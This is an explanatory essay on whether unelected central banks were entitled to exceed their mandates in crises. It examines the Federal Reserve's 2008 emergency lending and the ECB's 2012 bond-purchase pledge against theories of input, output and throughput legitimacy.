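# Central Banks' Crisis Actions Beyond Their Mandate: Unelected Power Justified by Results

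## Why central banks are unelected, and what output legitimacy means

Twice between 2008 and 2012, unelected central bankers took emergency action that stretched, and on some readings broke, the laws that gave them their powers. In 2008 the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) lent to firms well outside ordinary banking. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB), which issues the euro, pledged to buy the bonds of euro states in trouble. Defenders justify both actions mainly by their results, pointing out that the panics ended. Critics answer that good results cannot replace permission from elected bodies. Understanding this dispute requires knowing why legislatures put central banks out of voters' reach and what could make unelected power legitimate.

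### What a central bank does

A central bank issues a country's money and acts as banker to its commercial banks. It influences interest rates across the economy by changing the short-term rate at which those banks lend and borrow. Lower rates encourage spending and hiring, but push up prices if they last too long. Many central banks also supervise banks.

Central banks' powers are broader than they first appear. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, listed them in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Finance & Development (2020). The power to create money is latently a power to tax, because surprise inflation reduces the real value of savings and debts. Central banks can pick winners and losers when they lend in an emergency. The terms they set for lending and buying assets steer credit towards some borrowers and away from others. Bank supervisors also, in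 effect, make law and judge breaches of it.

A mandate is the set of goals and powers that the law gives a central bank. Congress told the Fed to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". The EU treaties gave the ECB price stability as its main goal. Every mandate leaves some room for judgment, since no legislature can set interest rates years ahead, but some leave a great deal. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, complains that Congress asked the Fed to look after the "safety and soundness" of banking groups, a goal he considers too vague to check.

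Tucker counts an agency as independent when it controls its policy tools, its policymakers have job security and it does not need a yearly budget vote. The Fed meets all three conditions. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only "for cause", and the Fed sets its own budget. Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, judged the ECB more insulated from elected governments than any national central bank had ever been, including Germany's Bundesbank.

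### Why legislatures gave up control

The standard argument for central bank independence is that a government that controls interest rates will be tempted to cut them some months before an election. Jobs and spending pick up quickly, while the inflation arrives after the vote. Workers and lenders learn to expect this and demand higher wages and higher interest in advance, so the country ends up with the inflation and little of the extra employment. People have little reason to believe a politician's promise to stop, because the temptation returns with every election. A legislature can make what economists call a credible commitment to stable prices, one that people have some reason to believe, by handing the decision to officials who never stand for office.

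Tucker, drawing on the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, argues that unelected officials would behave better than politicians because they want a professional reputation for doing the job the law set them, whereas politicians want re-election. This incentive works only if the law defines the job clearly. It can also fail if the wrong person is appointed. Tucker's example is the Fed chairman Arthur Burns, who had the legal protections of an independent official but did not use them and, in Tucker's account, put Richard Nixon's prospects in the 1972 election ahead of the Fed's statutory mandate.

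Central bank independence also protects the legislature's power over spending. A president who controlled the central bank could create money to pay for favored projects without asking the elected assembly for it. Tucker therefore thinks anyone who cares about the separation of powers should want independence, whatever they believe about inflation.

Both arguments are open to dispute. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that when the main problem is too little inflation, the commitment argument "loses its force". Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to supply the stimulus the economy needed after 2008, because low rates anger savers, who vote in large numbers, and because nobody would have trusted the politicians not to inflate away the public debt. The return of high inflation in 2021 greatly weakened Summers's point. A deeper problem,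 as Tucker concedes, is that most of government has trouble making believable promises. This is true of tax policy, yet few people want an unelected board to set taxes. So credible commitment explains why independence might be useful, but doesn't show that it is acceptable in a democracy.

American judges recently had to face that gap. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss a Fed governor, Lisa Cook, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies, according to the Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means* (2026). No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111 years. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of nine justices kept Cook in office while the litigation continued, because the president had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. They also held that the Fed's protection from removal is constitutional.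 Chief Justice John Roberts traced the tradition of independence back to the Revolutionary War, when the Continental Congress printed so much currency that it became nearly worthless, then gave the power to create money to a bank it did not run. Alexander Hamilton wanted that bank's successor to be able to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

On the same day, the Court stripped this kind of protection from the Federal Trade Commission, in a ruling that reaches other agencies exercising executive power. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), a law firm's summary of both decisions, attributes the Fed's exemption to its historical pedigree. Justice Clarence Thomas disputed that pedigree in his dissent, arguing that the early national banks did not set monetary policy or rescue other banks. He called the majority's policy arguments for an independent central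 bank "ultimately arguments against the Constitution". The majority warned in a footnote that it was not endorsing new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and another law firm, Jones Day (2026), lists the extent of the Fed's executive power among the questions still open.

### Bank runs and the lender of last resort

Keeping prices stable is only part of a central bank's job. Roberts also counted the panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907 among the harms of having no central bank. The 1907 panic began with a failed attempt to corner the copper market and brought down about 2,000 firms and 130 banks. Many banks that fail in a panic have made bad loans, but a bank that has made none can fail too.

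Suppose a bank holds $10 million in cash and $90 million in business loans, which the borrowers will repay in full over several years. It owes its depositors $92 million, so it is solvent by $8 million, but they can demand their money today. A rumor leads depositors to withdraw $30 million. The bank pays out its $10 million in cash and must sell loans to raise the other $20 million. Buyers are short of cash themselves and have no time to inspect the loans, so they offer 70 cents on the dollar. At that price, the bank has to sell about $28.6 million of loans to raise $20 million. It is left with $61.4 million in loans and $62 million in deposits to repay, so it is now insolvent even though no borrower has defaulted.

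The depositors acted sensibly. Even someone who knows that every loan is good does best to join the queue if others are queuing, because the people at the back may get nothing. Fear of a run is therefore enough to cause one. Tucker cites the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig for this weakness, which is inherent in using deposits that people can withdraw at any time to fund loans that are repaid slowly. Runs also spread, because once one bank has sold loans at 70 cents, depositors elsewhere start to wonder what their own bank's loans would fetch.

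A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends in a panic when private lenders will not. It can do this because it creates the money it lends. In the example, it would lend the bank $20 million and take loans as collateral, which it would keep if the bank did not repay. The bank would hold on to its loans, collect them in full and repay the central bank. Even at 8 percent for a year, the borrowing would cost $1.6 million, compared with a loss of $8.6 million on the forced sale. If depositors had known beforehand that the cash would be there, most would never have queued.

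The classic rule for such lending comes from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist. In Tucker's paraphrase, central banks should make clear that they will lend early and without limit, to sound firms, against good collateral, at rates above those of normal times. Lending has to be unlimited because a capped fund encourages people to run before it is empty. Collateral protects the public if the borrower fails. The high rate deters banks that could borrow elsewhere and gives the rest a reason to repay once the panic is over.

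It is hard to judge whether a bank is "sound" during a panic. At the panic price of 70 cents, the bank in the example had assets of $73 million against debts of $92 million, so it was insolvent even before any withdrawals. At the value its borrowers would eventually repay, it was solvent. Officials cannot know for certain which figure is right when they decide whether to lend. If they value the assets too high, the public takes on losses that belonged to the bank's owners and creditors, and if they value them too low, a healthy bank fails and may take others with it. Bagehot's rule covers what to do after officials have made this judgment but gives them little help in making it, which is a large part of why emergency lending is never a purely technical matter.

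Governments can also suffer something like a bank run. Investors who fear that a state cannot pay its debts demand higher interest, which drains the state's budget until it really cannot pay. In a country with its own currency, the central bank can step in. Scharpf (2013), in *Political Legitimacy in a Non-optimal Currency Area*, points out that states gave up this protection when they joined the euro, and that the treaty ban on monetary financing, in which a central bank funds a government, seemed to prevent the ECB from providing it instead.

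### Three kinds of legitimacy

Scharpf, a German political scientist, supplied much of the vocabulary scholars use to argue about such powers. In his account, people who regard a government as legitimate feel obliged to comply even with decisions that hurt their interests, and even when they could easily get away with disobeying. The more a decision hurts, the stronger the justification it needs. In modern democracies, Scharpf argues, that justification comes from two sources, which he named in 1970. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf 1999) applied them to a continent where national governments were losing the capacity to solve problems and European institutions were only partly making up for the loss.

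Input legitimacy is the claim that power is rightful because the people authorized it through elections and representatives. The Fed has some of this indirectly, because an elected Congress wrote its mandate and an elected president and Senate choose its governors. Scharpf adds that ordinary legislation must be able to reverse central banks' choices or end their independence if they stay in conflict with what political majorities want. Congress could do that to the Fed. The ECB's mandate is in a treaty that member states can change only unanimously, so its claim to continuing consent is weaker.

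Output legitimacy, or government for the people, is the claim that power is rightful because it solves problems well for the people it affects. For the ECB, the obvious evidence is low inflation, which Scharpf grants it achieved for the euro area as a whole in the years before the crisis. But he also argues that its single interest rate was too high for Germany and too low for Ireland and Spain, where it fed a property boom that ended in a crash. Anyone who justifies power by its results therefore has to specify who got those results and over what period.

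Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between input and output. It is the claim that power is rightful because officials exercise it openly, fairly and accountably. The Fed provides throughput when it publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings and its chair answers questions in Congress. Tucker complains that central banks went into the 2008 crisis without having published how they would use their discretion as lenders of last resort, which was a lack of throughput.

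Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, report that scholars often assume input and output legitimacy can offset each other, so that good results can make up for thin participation and voters' approval can make up for poor results. Careful procedure, or throughput, cannot make up for bad policy or a lack of consent, but corrupt or biased procedure can undermine both input and output legitimacy. Schmidt and Wood cite Scharpf's 1999 book for the trade-off between input and output, but his 2003 paper is more guarded. He writes there that performance on one dimension cannot "fully substitute for deficits in another", and that in every kind of democracy the institutions answerable to voters tend to dominate.

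Moravcsik and Sangiovanni note in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU* that Scharpf lists central banking, along with constitutional courts and criminal prosecution, among the tasks that democracies have good reason to delegate. But his version of output legitimacy requires more than a run of successes. It depends on trust that institutions' policies will *generally* solve common problems, and the institutions must also guard against abuse by the people who run them. On this view, the limits on a central bank's power are part of its output legitimacy. A single rescue that worked but exceeded those limits fits the theory much less well than people who borrow the phrase tend to suppose.

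### Lawful, right, and entitled

Arguments about crisis measures often confuse three questions: whether the act was lawful, whether it was the right thing to do, and whether the actor had the right to do it. For example, a central bank whose statute allows loans only to banks might lend to an insurance company anyway, after which the panic stops and the insurer repays with interest. A court could find the loan unlawful. An economist could show that it prevented a depression, or that it was reckless even though it succeeded, since a decision should be judged on what officials could have known at the time. Neither finding would establish whether those officials had the right to make the decision.

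A loan may also satisfy every clause of the statute and still commit the public to a choice that no elected body ever considered. Tucker therefore holds that judges who police the arbitrary use of power "cannot cure a democratic deficit". A ruling that the loan was lawful does not settle whether the central bank was entitled to make that choice.

The defense from results holds that central banks were entitled to act because their actions worked. But a neighbor who secretly invests someone's savings had no right to touch the money, even if the investment doubles it. Most people would say that a neighbor who breaks down a door to put out a fire does have the right to do so, even if the house burns down anyway. The fire suggests that emergencies change who may act, and that the permission comes from the emergency and the lack of time to ask rather than from the outcome.

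### What "beyond mandate" can mean

The charge that a central bank went beyond its mandate is similarly loose, and it covers accusations of very different weight.

- An act may go against the wording of the law. The ECB would do this if it bought new bonds directly from a finance ministry, which the treaties forbid.
- The law may permit the act only on a strained reading. Critics say this of the Fed's purchases of assets in 2008, which it structured as loans because the statute let it lend.
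- The act may be lawful but outside the role that the law's authors foresaw. Tucker gives the ECB as his example: it should have consulted elected politicians before using its powers in ways that neither they nor the public had contemplated.

People who agree on what a central bank did can still disagree about whether it exceeded its mandate. *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* (Fettig, 2008) traces Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which lets the Fed lend beyond ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Congress added the clause in 1932, and over the next four years the regional Reserve Banks made 123 loans under it, worth about $1.5 million in total. In March 2008 the Fed used the same clause to lend $29 billion so that JPMorgan Chase could take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. The clause covers "any individual, partnership, or corporation", so a lawyer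 reading only the text might see nothing irregular in the 2008 loan, while a historian comparing the sums might doubt that anyone in 1932 had such a loan in mind.

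## How the Federal Reserve lent beyond ordinary banks in 2008

By 2008 a large part of American finance ran outside ordinary banks. Investment banks such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers bought securities with money they borrowed overnight, much of it through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. If its lenders then refuse to renew the loan, the firm is in the same position as a bank facing a run.

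The Fed could lend to commercial banks at any time against collateral. To lend to other firms, it used Section 13(3). Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt, who were the top lawyers at the Fed's Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury during the crisis, defend how the government used that power in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response* (2018). They write that until October 2008 no agency had any other way to help a troubled financial firm that was not a bank. They also point out that a government body, unlike a private company, may do only what the law permits, so the Fed needed statutory authority for everything it did.

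The New York Fed, the regional Reserve Bank that deals with Wall Street, had made some preparations. Before the crisis, its legal department compiled the *Doomsday Book* (2006), a collection of emergency documents and memoranda.

### What Section 13(3) required

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, sets out the law as it stood in 2008. The main conditions for a loan were these:

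- At least five of the Board's seven governors had to find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent".
- The help had to take the form of credit. The statute let a Reserve Bank "discount" notes, which means advancing money on a promise to repay.
- The borrower's note had to be "indorsed or otherwise secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank that made the loan. An endorsement is another party's promise to pay if the borrower does not.
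- The Reserve Bank had to obtain evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.

Hardly anyone disputes that 2008 was an emergency. Most of the legal argument is about whether the Fed's loans were properly secured, a condition that Congress had loosened over the years. The 1932 text required a loan to be both endorsed and secured, but from 1935 either was enough. Until 1991 the Fed could accept only the kinds of paper that banks could bring to its ordinary lending window. Congress dropped that rule after the 1987 stock market crash so that the Fed could lend to securities firms, including investment banks, which lawmakers in 1932 may not have imagined.

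Section 13(3) did not specify how much security was enough. An earlier proposal to give the same power to a different agency would have required its loans to be "fully and adequately" secured, but Section 13(3) does not contain those words. Alvarez and colleagues argue that a Reserve Bank must still reasonably expect full repayment, because the section authorizes credit and not gifts. If it lends $100 and expects to get $80 back, it has made a grant of $20. This reading is sensible, but it makes the test depend on what the lender believes, and in 2008 nobody outside the Fed had to confirm that belief.

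How far each of the Fed's actions strained the statute depends mainly on what secured the loan. By that measure, its two programs for securities dealers had the strongest legal basis, the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG were more doubtful, and its purchases of commercial paper were the most doubtful.

### Lending to securities dealers

Primary dealers are the large securities firms that trade with the Fed when it buys and sells government bonds. There were 20 of them at the end of 2007, including Bear Stearns. On March 11, 2008, the Fed announced the Term Securities Lending Facility, which let dealers borrow Treasury bonds for 28 days by pledging mortgage securities and other assets. They could then use the bonds to raise cash from lenders who no longer wanted mortgage securities.

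The Fed already lent Treasury bonds to dealers overnight, but under this program it lent them for longer and accepted a wider range of collateral. It required collateral worth more than the loan, and if the collateral fell short, it could pursue the dealer for the difference, a right called recourse. The program also had a second legal basis, since the Federal Reserve (2009) described it as resting on the joint authority of the Board and the Federal Open Market Committee, the body that sets interest rates.

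The Primary Dealer Credit Facility followed on March 16 and went a little further, because it lent dealers cash. The loans were overnight, at the rate the Fed charged banks, and were again made with recourse and against collateral worth more than the loan. The Fed later accepted some company shares as collateral. That made the loans riskier, but the statute left the choice of collateral to the Reserve Bank, and Congress had cleared the way for lending to dealers in 1991. A strong legal case against either program is difficult to make. The policy objection is stronger, because the Fed supervises the banks it lends to but did not supervise dealers for their safety and soundness.

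### Bear Stearns

On Thursday, March 13, Bear Stearns told the New York Fed that many of its repo lenders would not renew their loans the next day and that it would probably have to file for bankruptcy. The firm had nearly $400 billion in assets. The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study, reports that the firm's ready cash had fallen by $16 billion in a week.

On Friday morning the Fed lent $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of Bear's securities. The money went through JPMorgan Chase, which passed it on to Bear without taking any of the risk. JPMorgan was formally the borrower, and a loan to a bank would not normally need emergency powers. But Bear owned all the collateral and the Fed had no claim on JPMorgan, so the Board treated the loan as one to Bear and invoked Section 13(3).

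The Federal Reserve Board had only four of the five votes it needed, because two of its seven seats were vacant and one governor was traveling and could not be reached. The lawyers used a provision that Congress had added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which lets fewer than five governors act if those available are unanimous and immediate action is necessary. The four governors approved the loan unanimously. At the New York Fed, William Dudley, who ran the markets group, opposed the loan, as did Meg McConnell, a close adviser to the bank's president, Timothy Geithner.

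The loan did not stop the run. Bear's shares fell nearly 40 percent in the first half hour of trading, and State Street, a Boston bank, refused to lend to Bear overnight even after Geithner called to say the Fed stood behind the firm. The Board had authorized the loan for up to 28 days, but on Friday evening Geithner and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told Bear's chief executive that he had until Monday to find a solution.

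JPMorgan agreed on Sunday to buy Bear, but it would not take about $30 billion of Bear's assets, most of them tied to mortgages. The New York Fed created a special purpose vehicle, a company whose only job is to hold particular assets, and named it Maiden Lane. The Fed lent Maiden Lane $28.82 billion and JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion, and Maiden Lane used the $29.97 billion to buy the assets from Bear. As it sold them, it would repay the Fed first and JPMorgan second. Leaving interest aside, JPMorgan would therefore bear the first $1.15 billion of losses. The Fed would bear any further losses, with no right to recover them from JPMorgan, and would keep any gains.

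| Change in the assets' value | Total gain or loss | JPMorgan | Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% fall | -$0.90 billion | -$0.90 billion | none |
| 10% fall | -$3.00 billion | -$1.15 billion | -$1.85 billion |
| 10% rise | +$3.00 billion | none | +$3.00 billion |

JPMorgan's loan protected the Fed against a fall of up to 3.8 percent in the assets' value. With an ordinary secured loan, JPMorgan itself would have borrowed the $28.82 billion against these assets. If they had then fallen 10 percent, the Fed could have sold them for $26.97 billion and billed JPMorgan for the missing $1.85 billion. If they had risen 10 percent, JPMorgan would have kept the profit.

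Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in the *Minnesota Law Review* (2017) that the Maiden Lane deal was a purchase, not a secured loan. The table supports him, since the Fed took all the gains and all the losses beyond a thin cushion, as an owner would. Section 13(3) authorized the Fed to lend, but not to buy mortgage securities from an investment bank.

Alvarez and colleagues reply that the Fed believed the collateral would cover the loan. The vehicle also let the Fed decide when to sell, so it could wait for prices to recover, and it made the assets easier to audit. These are good reasons for using a vehicle, but they would justify an outright purchase equally well. A better argument for the Fed is that loans without recourse are common and that, since 1935, the statute had accepted security without an endorsement. In some American states a homeowner can surrender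 the house and owe nothing more, and the mortgage still counts as a loan, but the lender doesn't collect the profit when the price of the house goes up.

The Fed's reasoning on Friday is also somewhat hard to reconcile with its decision on Sunday. On Friday, the Board looked past JPMorgan to identify the real borrower. If it had looked past Maiden Lane in the same way on Sunday, it would have found the New York Fed lending to a company it had created and controlled.

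### AIG

The insurer American International Group (AIG) needed rescuing six months later. Credit rating agencies had downgraded it, which entitled its trading partners to demand roughly $14–15 billion in collateral at once. On September 16 the Fed gave AIG a two-year credit line of up to $85 billion, with interest set 8.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate for lending between banks. In return the government received a 79.9 percent stake in the company.

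The AIG loan was more orthodox than Maiden Lane in one respect, because AIG was a real borrower that owed the money. The doubts concern the collateral and the shares. Among other collateral, AIG pledged its stakes in insurance subsidiaries, which had no market price. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, considers the value of these stakes so uncertain that they might have been worth less than the loan. Alvarez and colleagues regard them as substantial assets in large and viable companies.

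Section 13(3) covers interest rates but does not mention taking shares in a borrower. The lawyers answer that private lenders to troubled firms often ask for shares, and that the Federal Reserve Act gives Reserve Banks the "incidental powers" they need to carry on the business of banking. They add that without the stake, the public would have carried the risk while AIG's existing shareholders kept the benefit. That is a strong argument for the policy, but the legal argument stretches the word "incidental" to cover a four-fifths stake in a giant insurer. AIG shareholders later challenged the stake in court.

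In November, less than two months after setting the original terms, the government cut the loan's interest rate by 5.5 percentage points and extended its term to five years, because it feared that harsh terms would cause AIG to fail. Rating agencies had doubted that the company could keep up its payments to the Fed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Fed lent only where it expected full repayment. The Fed then set up two more Maiden Lane vehicles to take on assets connected with AIG. It lent $19.5 billion to one, where AIG put in $1 billion to absorb the first losses, and $24.3 billion to the other, where AIG put in $5 billion. The assets could fall by about 5 percent in the first vehicle and 17 percent in the second before the Fed lost money. The objection to the Bear Stearns purchase also applies to both vehicles.

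### Commercial paper

Commercial paper is short-term debt that large companies sell to investors to finance their daily business, generally without pledging collateral. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, were among the main buyers. On September 16 one of them, the Reserve Fund, announced that losses on Lehman's debt had pushed its shares below a dollar. Investors tried to pull an estimated $250 billion out of money market funds, including funds that had no Lehman debt, and the funds reduced their holdings of commercial paper.

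The Fed announced the Commercial Paper Funding Facility on October 7. Through it, the Fed lent to another special purpose vehicle, which bought three-month paper directly from the companies that issued it. The New Bagehot Project's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility (US)* puts total purchases at $738 billion, with $350 billion outstanding in January 2009, when the vehicle was about twelve times the size of the original Maiden Lane.

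Officials had planned for private investors to own the vehicle and take the first losses, as JPMorgan had done for Bear Stearns. They could not persuade any to do so, so the only cushion came from what the issuers paid. If the vehicle bought $100 billion of unsecured paper, the 2 percentage points a year that issuers paid above a benchmark rate would come to $0.5 billion over three months. Even if all of that went towards losses, a 3 percent loss on the paper would cost the Fed $2.5 billion and a 10 percent loss would cost it $9.5 billion. The cushion would grow with each new round of three-month paper, and losses on that scale were unlikely because the vehicle bought only highly rated paper. But the statute required security, which a good credit rating does not provide.

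The Fed's lawyers had two arguments that the loans were secured, and Posner rejects both. One relied on the vehicle. According to the New York Fed's *Commercial Paper Funding Facility* (2009), which sets out the program's terms, all the vehicle's assets secured the Fed's loan to it. But for unsecured paper, those assets were only the companies' promises to pay, together with the fees. Putting a company between the Fed and the issuers added nothing that the Fed could seize if an issuer defaulted. The Federal Reserve included the vehicle in the New York Fed's balance sheet. If a loan to such a company counts as secured, a Reserve Bank could use the same method to buy shares or office buildings, and the security requirement would rule out almost nothing.

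The other argument relied on the fees. Alvarez and colleagues reason that an endorsement is a kind of insurance, because someone other than the borrower promises to cover a default. Issuers of unsecured paper paid an extra premium into a pool that would absorb losses, so each issuer was in effect helping to insure the others. The argument has some substance, since one company's premium could pay for another's default. But an endorser promises to pay the debt, whereas the pool could pay only what it held. Lenders also routinely charge risky borrowers more and set some of the money aside for defaults, which doesn't make their unsecured loans secured. Ball adds that the Fed based the fee on dubious assumptions about how many issuers would default.

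### Lehman Brothers

Officials who had interpreted Section 13(3) broadly enough to allow all of this lending said that the same section prevented them from saving Lehman Brothers, the fourth-largest American investment bank. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15, the day before the Fed rescued AIG.

The British bank Barclays had come close to buying Lehman over the preceding weekend. British regulators would not let the deal go ahead without a shareholder vote, which would take a month or two to organize, and until then someone would have to guarantee Lehman's trading debts without limit. Alvarez and colleagues say the Fed could not do this because it had no basis for expecting full repayment. Nobody was willing to endorse the credit, and firms that had examined Lehman's accounts that weekend reported large hidden losses. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told the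 Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that the only way to save Lehman "would have been by breaking the law".

This argument is convincing for an unlimited guarantee, because no amount of collateral can cover an unlimited sum. It is less convincing for a loan of a definite size, the alternative examined by Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University. Using realistic values, he puts Lehman's assets and its debts at about $570 billion each. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so those creditors could not join a run. If all the others had demanded repayment at once and Lehman had been unable to sell anything, it would have needed to borrow $455 billion, with $570 billion of assets to pledge. The assets could have lost another fifth of their value before the collateral fell short.

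Ball also estimated, more speculatively, that about $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months. He concludes that it had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed's existing program for dealers would have accepted as collateral. On those figures, the collateral could have lost a third of its value before the Fed was exposed, compared with 3.8 percent in the Bear Stearns deal.

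Records from the time are also hard to reconcile with the official account. Ball found long discussions among Fed staff about how to help Lehman, but no evidence that they had determined whether its collateral was adequate, and no discussion of legal obstacles under Section 13(3). The commission later asked Bernanke for the dollar size of the shortfall, and he did not provide it. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel and a co-author of the lawyers' defense, told the commission that a loan to Lehman's parent company "was never seriously considered".

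The Fed also closed off the alternatives. It refused to let Lehman's London subsidiary borrow from the dealer program, although it opened the program to the London subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch from September 21. It lent between $20 billion and $28 billion to Lehman's New York dealer that week, but only against assets the dealer had held the previous Friday, so other parts of Lehman could not transfer collateral to it. Posner concludes that the law did not forbid a rescue.

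Colleagues of Ball dispute his conclusion in *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a post on the blog Money and Banking. They doubt that Lehman was solvent, that the Fed could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a rescue would have limited the crisis. The doubt about solvency is reasonable, since Ball's own estimates of Lehman's net worth range from $13 billion to minus $2 billion. But Section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent, and a lender with enough good collateral gets its money back even if the borrower fails. Whether a rescue would have limited the crisis is a separate question from whether it was legal. Ball's collateral estimates depend on prices in a collapsing market and could be wrong, but it is harder to explain why the Fed made no calculation of its own if collateral decided the matter.

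Ball attributes the decision to let Lehman fail mainly to Paulson, who had no legal authority over the Fed's loans. Critics had attacked Paulson for the Bear Stearns rescue, and he ruled out help for Lehman, saying "I can't be Mr. Bailout". Ball also thinks officials underestimated the damage the bankruptcy would do. Section 13(3) set conditions for lending but gave no guidance on which firms to save. Choosing which firms to save is an example of an authorization gap, a consequential choice for which the mandate gives no clear instruction. Letting Lehman fail was as large a choice as saving Bear Stearns, and no elected body made either one.

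### The turn to Congress

By mid-September the Fed's power to lend was no longer enough. A firm whose debts exceed its assets needs new capital, since another loan only adds to its debts. Neither the Fed nor the Treasury had the authority to provide capital. On September 19 the Treasury used the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of about $50 billion, to guarantee money market funds. Alvarez and colleagues call this "novel and creative" but lawful, reasoning that runs on the funds could weaken the dollar.

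Paulson and Bernanke then asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congressional leaders negotiated a much longer bill, and on September 29 the House of Representatives rejected it by 228 votes to 205. Share prices plunged. The Senate passed an amended version on October 1. The House approved it by 263 to 171 on October 3, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act.

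Congress had voted on a plan to buy troubled assets, but the act defined these to include "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Treasury secretary judged necessary for financial stability, after consulting the Fed's chairman. The Treasury soon used the money to buy shares in banks. Some members of Congress criticized the purchases, but their legal basis was much firmer than Maiden Lane's because the statute's wording covered them. In an open vote, Congress had given the secretary nearly as much freedom as the Fed had claimed for itself under Section 13(3).

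The act also let the Treasury's guarantee of money market funds continue but prohibited any similar future use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund. This comes close to ratification after the fact, in which a legislature approves what officials have already done without clear authority. The act treated the Fed's lending differently by requiring the Fed to tell congressional committees the terms and justification of any new Section 13(3) assistance within seven days, and to update them every 60 days.

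Before voting on the $700 billion bill, legislators could read it and question Paulson and Bernanke. They knew the outlines of the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues, but not which firms were borrowing from the Fed's wider programs, because the Fed kept the names confidential. On October 1, the day of the Senate vote, the two dealer programs and a third that supported money market funds had a combined $534 billion outstanding, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's report. Congress had spent two weeks debating the bill but had not voted on any of this lending.

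Bernanke had also given legislators an account of Lehman's failure that he later disowned. He testified on September 23 that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare, without mentioning collateral or the law. In 2010 he told the commission that he regretted not being more straightforward. According to Ball, Bernanke first said publicly that Lehman had lacked the collateral for a legal loan when he gave a speech on October 7. That was four days after the rescue act became law and the same day the Fed announced it would start buying commercial paper.

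## How the European Central Bank's 2012 pledge worked

The Fed could cite a clause that Congress had written for emergencies, but the European treaties gave the ECB no comparable clause for governments in trouble. In Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), the program it announced in September 2012, the ECB promised to buy government bonds but never had to buy any. There are therefore no loans or special purpose vehicles to examine, and the evidence is mostly a speech, a press release and officials' accounts of both.

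### What the treaties allowed

The treaties' focus on price stability left the ECB only a small role in banking crises. The legal scholar Daniel Wilsher, in *Ready to do whatever it takes?* (2013), notes that the ECB had to support the national authorities that supervised banks but had no duty to keep the financial system stable.

No single government stood behind the ECB either. When a national central bank suffers heavy losses, its finance ministry can restore its capital out of taxes. The ECB started with €5 billion in capital, and the treaties had no procedure for adding more after a failed rescue, so it would have had to appeal to every euro government. It could always create euros to cover its losses, but creating enough to cover large ones could push up prices, and its job was to keep prices stable.

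Two treaty articles limited what anyone could do for a state that was running out of money. Article 125 stops member states from taking on one another's debts. Article 123 bans monetary financing, which includes lending to governments and buying bonds directly from them. *Did the German court do Europe a favour?* (2014), by the economist Ashoka Mody, explains that the treaty was meant to make each state responsible for its own budget. If the ECB funded a government that failed to repay it, taxpayers in other countries could have to cover the loss.

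Article 123 does not cover purchases from investors who already own the bonds, known as secondary-market purchases, and the ECB's statute lists outright purchases among its tools. But buying bonds from investors can have much the same effect as buying them from governments. Suppose a bank buys €1 billion of new bonds from a finance ministry on Monday because it expects to sell them to the ECB on Tuesday. The ECB has bought nothing from the government, yet the government has €1 billion that it might not otherwise have raised. Critics could not easily argue that OMT broke the wording of the law, so they argued that it relied on a strained reading or gave the ECB a role the treaty's drafters had ruled out.

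Wilsher defends the ECB by arguing that the ban reflected an economic doctrine more than a legal rule. The doctrine concerns moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. This argument is hard to accept for direct purchases, which Article 123 plainly forbids, but more plausible for purchases on the secondary market.

### How fear of a breakup could fulfill itself

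On July 4, 2006, Greece paid only 0.31 percentage points more than Germany to borrow for ten years, and Italy 0.30. Investors evidently thought that no country would default or leave the euro. Six years later, BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012) reported that Spain's ten-year borrowing rate had reached a record 7.6 percent and described anything above 7 percent as generally unsustainable.

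Investors who fear that a state will default demand higher interest rates, which can help cause the default. A state with debt of 120 percent of GDP pays 3.6 percent of GDP a year in interest at a rate of 3 percent. If the rate rises to 7 percent, it eventually pays 8.4 percent. The increase is gradual because old bonds keep their old rates until they fall due. If the state replaces a seventh of its debt each year, its interest bill rises by about 0.7 percent of GDP a year for seven years. To cover this, the state can raise taxes and cut spending, which shrinks the economy, or it can borrow still more at 7 percent. A state that could have paid its debts at 3 percent may therefore be unable to pay them at 7 percent.

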